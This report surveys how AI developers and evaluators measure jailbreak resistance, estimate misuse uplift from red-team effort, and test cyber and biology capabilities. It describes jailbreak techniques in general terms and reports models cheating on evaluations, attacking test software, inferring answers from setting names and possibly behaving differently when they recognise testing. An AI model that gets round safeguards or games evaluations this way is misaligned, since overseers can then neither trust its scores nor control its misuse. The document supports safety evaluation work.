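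Many of Anthropic's measurements of resistance to universal jailbreaks came from other systems. The 50-hour average came from classifiers trained to block chemical weapons questions. The classifiers protecting Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, ran on smaller models and had to refuse fewer legitimate requests. The release version blocked 98.3 percent of a set of successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1 percent for the previous system, but those attackers hadn't been able to adapt to the new version.

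Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the unprotected-model group did significantly better than both. The jailbreak group had technical problems at first and received an extra day. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce the model's usefulness as much.

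The company measured how quickly it could repair the classifiers with a method Peng and colleagues had tested, which generates many variations on a known jailbreak. It trained on variations of attacks from the first half of its earlier red-teaming data and tested on the second half, where the attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deployment could take days. The repair also increased wrongful blocking on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

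Anthropic can start fixing a jailbreak only after someone notices it. To find jailbreaks, Anthropic relied on the bounty, outside firms watching public forums and black markets, and slower classifiers that review conversations afterwards. The public report gives no measured detection rates for these methods. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret, the time before discovery could matter much more than the hour or two it takes to train and check a new classifier.

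From all this, Anthropic estimated by judgement that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which allows for 36 to 73 such days a year. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need prolonged help. Anthropic considered six other routes, including secret jailbreaks, stolen weights and abuse of exemptions for vetted users, and judged each unlikely but did not quantify the likelihood. It also did not convert the 50 hours of attack effort into a level of risk, which AISI tries to do in its example safety case.

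### Criticism of the threshold and the trials

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. They want every study to also test the model alone, so that researchers can tell whether people are collaborating with it or just copying its answer. They also recommend enough participants to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

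The criticism of sample size affects Anthropic's two trials differently. In the first, uncertainty led to stronger protections, so a small sample encouraged caution. In the second, Anthropic cited the lack of a significant difference between the jailbreak and internet groups as evidence that the jailbreak was not much use. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test here, which checks whether the data can exclude any difference large enough to matter.

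Even so, few other developers were producing such evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team defends the trials by arguing that quizzes about biology can't establish whether a model is useful in practice, and that the model should be compared with what people can already do using the internet. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* supports the first point, finding that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Anthropic concedes that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real project, which also needs materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill, and it has funded longer studies of these factors.

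The threshold is also vaguely worded. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that companies turn phrases such as "significantly help" into incompatible tests, so their results can't be compared. The deployment standard is vague too, since it doesn't quantify "significant obstacles". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post written as news of the release emerged, says the commitments are voluntary and argues that the company was retreating from them.

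Anthropic acknowledged that others could read its standard more strictly. It argued that nobody can yet estimate the risk from solid real-world statistics, and that requiring perfect protection would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. It added that the policy's provisions for repairing safeguards are based on the assumption that some will fail. This is a fair defence of accepting imperfect safeguards, but it doesn't address the problem that Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to read it and then decided that it had met it.

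### The classifiers and protections of 2026

The results for Opus 4 are now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic has replaced both the classifiers and the models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further red teaming found in the earlier system. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless material. Others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had no access to the question.

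The researchers' first fix was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It required 50 percent more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so they next had a classifier that needs less computing screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a stronger one. In the final version, a probe does the first screening. The probe is a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computing. It also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the two work well together.

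| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak here is one that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the first and last systems were equally secure and every query had the same small chance of success, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15 percent of the time.

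Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version had also found none, but experts outside the programme later found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, and its system cards now refer to two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capability. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

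Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its general-access counterpart to Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of rerouted requests by about 85 percent, mostly for health and educational questions. Fable 5 still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional drug development. Vetted life scientists can apply for access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

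Repairs have also continued after release. One jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers a known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, between CB-1 and CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the existing biological safeguards.

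## Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate: the UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

In May 2025 AISI, working with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, published a way to estimate risk from attack effort, such as Anthropic's figure of 50 hours per universal jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would meaningfully help attackers if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore can't use an inability argument and has to show that its safeguards keep the harm the assistant adds below a set limit, such as an expected number of deaths or an amount of damage per year.

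The limit is there so that developers can base decisions on test results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers need a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. The paper builds on AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards, published that February. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and argues that all this is sufficient.

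### What the red team measures

The attacker in the example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests and puts classifiers on inputs and outputs. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its defences every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found.

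Threat experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the attacker's project, and they keep it from the staff who build the safeguards. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to answer the requests. They can use any wording, start with the easiest requests and buy jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the assistant would have said without safeguards. Each red teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates beyond the hours tested.

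The developer tests account bans separately, since red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account to their hours. A second red team works out that time by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

The red-team exercise also has to be adjusted for universal jailbreaks. A red teamer who had one could get answers to every request on the list in an afternoon, but in the example a real attacker benefits from at most three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time. The developer therefore updates its defences after every three successful requests, as well as every 24 hours, so that the red team has to find new jailbreaks about as often as an attacker would.

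### From hours to expected harm

The uplift model is a set of equations that turns these hours into a risk estimate. The red team supplies *E*(*r*), the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. Threat experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and the chance of success after *t* days without the assistant, p₀(*t*). Capability evaluations help them estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, p₁(*t*), and the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day (*Q*).

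Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay. An attacker who needs *r* answers would spend *r*/*Q* days on the project with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, so the chance of success with a protected assistant, p₂, satisfies

p₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p₁(*r*/*Q*).

Expected harm per year is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success, taken over attackers who give up after different lengths of time. The developer calculates this once with p₂ and once with p₀, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed equation for the world without the assistant contains p₁, but its definitions call for p₀.)

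The paper gives few values, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 100 people a year each spend 100 eight-hour days on an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. Their chance of success grows in proportion to the useful work they do. After 100 days, it is 0.1 percent without the assistant and 1 percent with an assistant that has no safeguards. They want three answers a day from the assistant. The developer has set a limit of $100 million a year in added damage.

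If the safeguards add 16 hours to each request, the attacker spends six days getting around them for every day of useful work. In 100 days, the attacker completes about 14 days of work, which gives a 0.14 percent chance of success. The uplift is $43 million, so the developer can release the assistant.

If someone finds an attack that takes only two hours per request, the attacker gets 57 days of useful work done, and the uplift rises to $471 million, almost five times the limit. The developer's safety case fails once an attack takes less than about 10 hours and 40 minutes per request.

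| Illustrative scenario | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10% | $100 million | none |
| Unprotected assistant | 1.00% | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| Safeguards cost 16 hours per request | 0.14% | $143 million | $43 million |
| Cheaper attack, 2 hours per request | 0.57% | $571 million | $471 million |
| 50 hours once, then no further cost | 0.94% | $938 million | $838 million |

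The last row is the most worrying because someone prepared to work for 100 days loses only six of them to a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find and then keeps working. Finding it would have to take 640 hours to bring the uplift down to the limit. In this model, safeguards are therefore much more effective if attackers have to keep spending time to get past them, which depends on the developer noticing and fixing jailbreaks quickly. It also means that jailbreaks must not be patched during the evaluation just because red teamers submitted them for grading, since real attackers don't submit theirs.

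The equations also produce a negative uplift in this example if the safeguards add more than 24 hours per request, because they treat attackers as continuing to use an assistant that slows them down. In reality attackers would stop using it, so a developer should treat any negative result as zero.

### Checking after release

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, and the red team keeps working after release. If the estimate starts rising towards the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

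To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. People already partway through an attack keep their progress and continue at the faster pace an unprotected assistant allows. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit. The developer's month starts when it identifies the problem, so the developer would have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

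The three-month figure is based on assumed inputs, though, and the method doesn't suit attacks that need only a few answers or take only a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem. This is a serious gap for hacking, where an AI agent might carry out much of an attack after a single request.

The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, discussing a similar calculation, suspects that the number of attacks would rise sharply if they became very profitable. In the illustrative example, if the assistant led twice as many people to try, the uplift would rise from $43 million to $186 million even with the same safeguards.

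### Do red teamers resemble attackers?

Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team stronger than the people it stands in for. The developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, since shareholders gain from a release. Red teamers also learn the score of each answer they submit, whereas a real novice might not know whether an answer was right until an experiment failed.

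These advantages make it reasonable to assume that a typical red teamer is better at this than a typical novice. But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else found. After release, far more people can look for jailbreaks, including skilled hobbyists with no interest in weapons, and one of them might post a working method online. If 100 attackers share a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find, the average effort is half an hour each. The expected-harm formula still works when attackers share methods, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are independent. But *E*(*r*) falls for everyone at once, and pre-release red teaming may not have predicted the drop.

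The amount of paid effort matters too. If Anthropic had ended its public challenge after five days, before anyone had passed, the results would have looked much more reassuring. Clymer and colleagues therefore continue the evaluation after release and let red teamers spend months on it. They also suggest buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice could pay, which by their definition could be almost $30,000. Automated attacks can also overturn any estimate based on human testers, and in February 2026 AISI introduced one that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

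The safety case must also include the claim that the assistant behaves the same way with red teamers as with real users. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues thought models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That argument looks weaker now that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If an assistant refuses more firmly when it suspects a red team, the measured effort will be higher than the effort real users would need.

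The rest of the safety case relies mostly on expert judgement. Experts have to confirm that novices following this one route are the only way the assistant could push the risk over the limit, that the requests are representative, and that the inputs to the uplift model are conservative. The paper calls the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but considers it generally better than no model. Its most useful result is probably the break-even cost, because people who disagree about the inputs can use it to see which disagreements would change the decision.

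### How long real jailbreaks take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked the safeguards of most leading developers, and it reports the results in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

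The trend is real but uneven across types of request and companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red teaming, Davies (2025) said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. He attributed the improvement to targeted investment by the companies, since more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. He also called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and noted that AISI's attacks had become more sophisticated as defences improved. Attack times measured in different years are therefore not fully comparable.

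AISI still broke cyber safeguards quickly in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks for agents. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The security company Penligent reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only hours, though the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the system.

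OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* nevertheless says that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI reasons that its safeguards focus on making malicious use at scale harder, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. This approach is sensible, and in the uplift model it forces attackers to repeat their effort instead of making it once. But to support its argument, OpenAI needs figures for how many jailbreaks it finds and how long they work before it fixes them.

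In the illustrative example, a seven-hour jailbreak that lasts forever reduces the uplift from $900 million to $891 million, but the uplift falls to $176 million if the attacker needs another seven hours for every request. AISI expects a novice to need far longer but doesn't say how much longer, so a developer can't put AISI's hours directly into the uplift model.

### FAR.AI's comparison of attack costs

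FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These were combined at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. In July 2026 the team compared the flagship models of four companies on requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one area.

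| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's choices raised the success rate from 6.3 to 77 percent against Grok and from 1.8 to 46 percent against Gemini. This is some of the clearest evidence that an effort estimate depends on who is attacking. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found, but much more efficiently.

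Biology was better defended than the other areas. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert found ten for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, although Grok's weaknesses in the other areas remained. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that an attack on Grok costing $58 worked in every area tested, but the technical report's biology results contradict this.

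The dollar figures are more useful for ranking the models than as prices. The order of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, but the amounts depend on the attacker's method. Under a more detailed calculation, an attacker who tries each chemistry jailbreak on a few requests before testing it fully would spend about $102 to break Grok, compared with $719 without the quick check. The figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they include the charges for using the model but not labour or banned accounts. FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so its results don't measure uplift. Its automated graders also missed about 24 percent of successful jailbreaks in a validation test, so the true counts may be higher.

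The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound based on the rule of three. It largely reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried, and twice as many failed attacks would roughly double it. It also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they cost more to run, but noted that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

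Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can matter. OpenAI's system card reported that AISI had found successful cyber jailbreaks. Days after it was published, in the week of July 13, FAR.AI tested the model and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed some of AISI's jailbreaks by then, and AISI had better access. Even so, as with GPT-Red, resistance to known techniques is weak evidence that a model will resist attackers who adapt.

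FAR.AI allows for this in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get it to give usable help in these areas. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already block. The standard doesn't establish that a passing model is secure. It also doesn't measure how much harm would follow from a failure, so it can't replace a safety case. However, it is much easier to check and doesn't require an estimate of how many terrorists there are.

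### Uplift compared with what?

Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely say what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Clymer and colleagues make this comparison by subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant. But that world might contain other AI models, and FAR.AI's results suggest some of them are easy to misuse.

If attackers in the illustrative example can already use a rival's poorly protected model, which gives them a 0.5 percent chance of success, expected damage without the developer's own assistant is $500 million. The easy attack that took two hours per request still leads to $571 million of damage, but the uplift is only $71 million, so the same broken safeguards now pass because the rival's are almost as bad.

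This comparison estimates how much difference it would make if this developer held back its product. If attackers can easily switch to another model, withholding one assistant may not prevent much harm. But if every company uses its competitors as the baseline, all of them can stay under their limits while the total risk keeps rising. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. A developer could report the risk against both baselines, using the fixed one for its safety limit and the current one to show what its own decision would change.

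## Arguing that a model cannot do enough harm: cyber capability evaluations

If a developer can show that its model would be of little use to attackers even with every safeguard removed, it doesn't need to know how long a jailbreak takes. In 2024 developers largely relied on this inability argument, often without writing it out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument for hacking.

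### The argument step by step

The top claim in their template is that the model, if released, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical limit, because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. The claim rests on five steps:

1. The developer separates known kinds of attack from new ones. It can list the known kinds and test for them. For attacks nobody has thought of yet, it promises to keep watch after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency.
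2. For the known kinds, experts write risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a technical person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. Evaluators can't test this on a real power grid, so they choose proxy tasks. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a test system and find a hidden string of characters. The pass marks come from how well people at different skill levels do without the model.
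4. Evaluators choose the settings for the test. The model might work alone, work with a person supervising it, or assist human volunteers. A skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model, so one setting may not be enough.
5. The results have to stay below the pass mark in every setting, and the evaluators have to show that they tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability.

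The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI that can't manage those won't manage harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but AI models have uneven abilities and may fail a task people find easy but succeed at a harder one.

Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters, or reasons their safety case could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model is bad at. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the risk models may leave them out. A company might also hesitate to take a profitable model offline.

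### What a red-team finding changes

If a red team gets a model to do something that the safety case treats as beyond the model's ability, what the developer has to change depends on why its evaluators missed that capability.

The developer may have missed a whole risk model. The 2024 template covers human attackers who get help from an AI. Goemans and colleagues left out AI systems that attack on their own, which were still speculative, but expected that the framework might have to cover them later. If a red team sees an agent break into a system that nobody told it to attack, the developer needs a new risk model with no human attacker, and tasks and pass marks to match.

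The risk model may instead have been right, but the proxy tasks too unlike real attacks. The evaluators then need a harder or more realistic task, ideally one based on what the red team did. If the tasks were fine, the model may have had too little time or poor tools. In that case, the evaluators have to adopt the red team's set-up as the new standard and rerun the old tests with it, including on earlier models if they want to compare them.

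### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The template's worked example would have required the model to stay below apprentice level.

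Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test single skills. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they are also unrealistic and rarely include the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

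The failed result was also out of date within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A developer who had argued in April that no model could complete Cooling Tower would have needed a new argument a month later.

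AISI also tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. If a company's best model can handle tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones, its successors would reach the dangerous ones in 16 months at the first rate and in about nine at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

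Both ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. This design works well for an inability argument as long as models fail, because a model that can't break into an undefended network is unlikely to break into a defended one. Once a model succeeds, that evidence of inability is gone, but the success doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company's network.

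### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges over the following months. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

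On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence (0.78 to the twelfth power is roughly 0.05). The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

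AISI listed many ways in which the test differed from a real attack, and they don't all point in the same direction:

| Condition | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Model safeguards off | None for an inability argument, which is about the model without safeguards |
| Automated protection on the machines, but no people or AI responding to alerts | Made success easier |
| A router set up wrongly, so the models could reach protected internal services directly | Made success easier by letting them skip the first stage |
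| One Windows protection off, and security updates from before September 2026 | Made success easier |
| Small network with no real users, cloud services or old leftover systems | Unclear, since these give real attackers both more obstacles and more openings |
| No human help, and a limited budget | Made success harder |

The router error is the most awkward of these. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outer machines first, but the error made this unnecessary. The runs therefore show that each model could find its own way through a network with good basic security once it could reach the internal systems, but not that either could have got in from outside. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

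If the router error was already there when Sol was attacking, Sol failed even with the extra access it gave, which is stronger evidence of inability than a failure under the intended conditions would have been.

No one can still argue that GPT-6 Astra is unable to attack a hardened network on its own. OpenAI had stopped making that kind of argument by August, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and it later rated Astra Critical. A narrower claim of inability might still hold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges, but seven is a small sample. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail a random seven about 6 percent of the time.

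### When a low score hides ability

Inability arguments depend on low scores, but a model can score low for reasons unrelated to its ability. The simplest is that evaluators stopped the test too early. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI later found that raising token limits changes how capable models look and how fast they appear to be improving.

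A compute limit is reasonable if real attackers face the same one, but this limit is cheap to exceed. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a full 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent. In a real network, early failures might alert defenders, which is another reason to include defenders in test ranges.

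Faulty tests also lower scores. OpenAI dropped an older test of AI research skills partly because a review found that it included problems nobody could have solved under the test conditions. If evaluators don't check for this, they can mistake failure on an impossible problem for a limit of the model.

Refusals are a bigger problem. An automatic grader marks each one as a wrong answer, so better safety training makes the model look less capable. Testers can avoid this by using a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, or by adjusting the scores afterwards.

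### Repairing the biology tests

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra includes examples of both methods. To check whether Astra could help a novice with a known biological threat, OpenAI gave the model four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI set indicative thresholds based on expert performance and reported each score twice, counting refusals first as failures and then as successes.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
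|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, but on the test of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people usually learn only by doing the work, it was above only when refusals were counted as correct answers. The two scores on that 60-question test correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Counting every refusal as correct is generous, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio leaves refused questions out in its own tests, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, still over the threshold.

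OpenAI's method counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives the upper limit on capability needed for an inability argument. On published protocols, Astra stayed below the threshold even when scored this way. But the method is bad for measuring progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100 percent, and a new model can appear to improve greatly just by refusing more. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores probably came from more refusals. OpenAI also attributes the jumps mostly to safety training.

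As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, and noted that laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion. It is considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because they may be saturated. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

OpenAI had already decided to replace two tests for the higher, Critical level, where a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. Saturation wasn't the reason, since Astra scored low on both. In one test, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one does. Astra scored 0 percent. Picking one candidate at random each time would score about 20 percent, so the low score was poor evidence that Astra didn't understand proteins. Some earlier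 versions of Astra had also worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one right answer. The other test scored DNA designs using another AI model's predictions, so a higher score might only have meant that Astra was better at imitating that model's mistakes.

The three replacements use unpublished laboratory measurements, which a model can't have memorised. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all three and on a fourth test that OpenAI kept. It came closest on the fourth, which involves ranking variants of a viral vector by how well they assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6. Sol's score was almost exactly the same. A helpful-only version of Astra did about as well as the ordinary version on the three new tests, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

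These are better tests, and they make the claim that Astra is below Critical in biology more credible. The thresholds are the weakest part. OpenAI calls them preliminary and set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also imperfect proxies for the danger, because predicting how a change to a well-studied protein affects its function is a much more constrained problem than designing something new.

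### When a high score is too high

OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges and a second cyber test because its best models had saturated them. On ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs code on web pages, Astra scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning effort. Memory may explain part of that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that.

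OpenAI rebuilt the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the new score as 39 percent and treats the drop from 100 percent as a measure of how little the original score meant. That goes a bit far, because the two figures may not be on the same scale. The original test gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory probably inflated its first score, but the rebuilt test does not support an inability argument either.

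Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, a form of reward hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software instead of the target. Every model AISI checked for cheating had tried it, and AISI had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the cheating rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 percent. AISI used another AI model to find the attempts and warns that it probably missed some.

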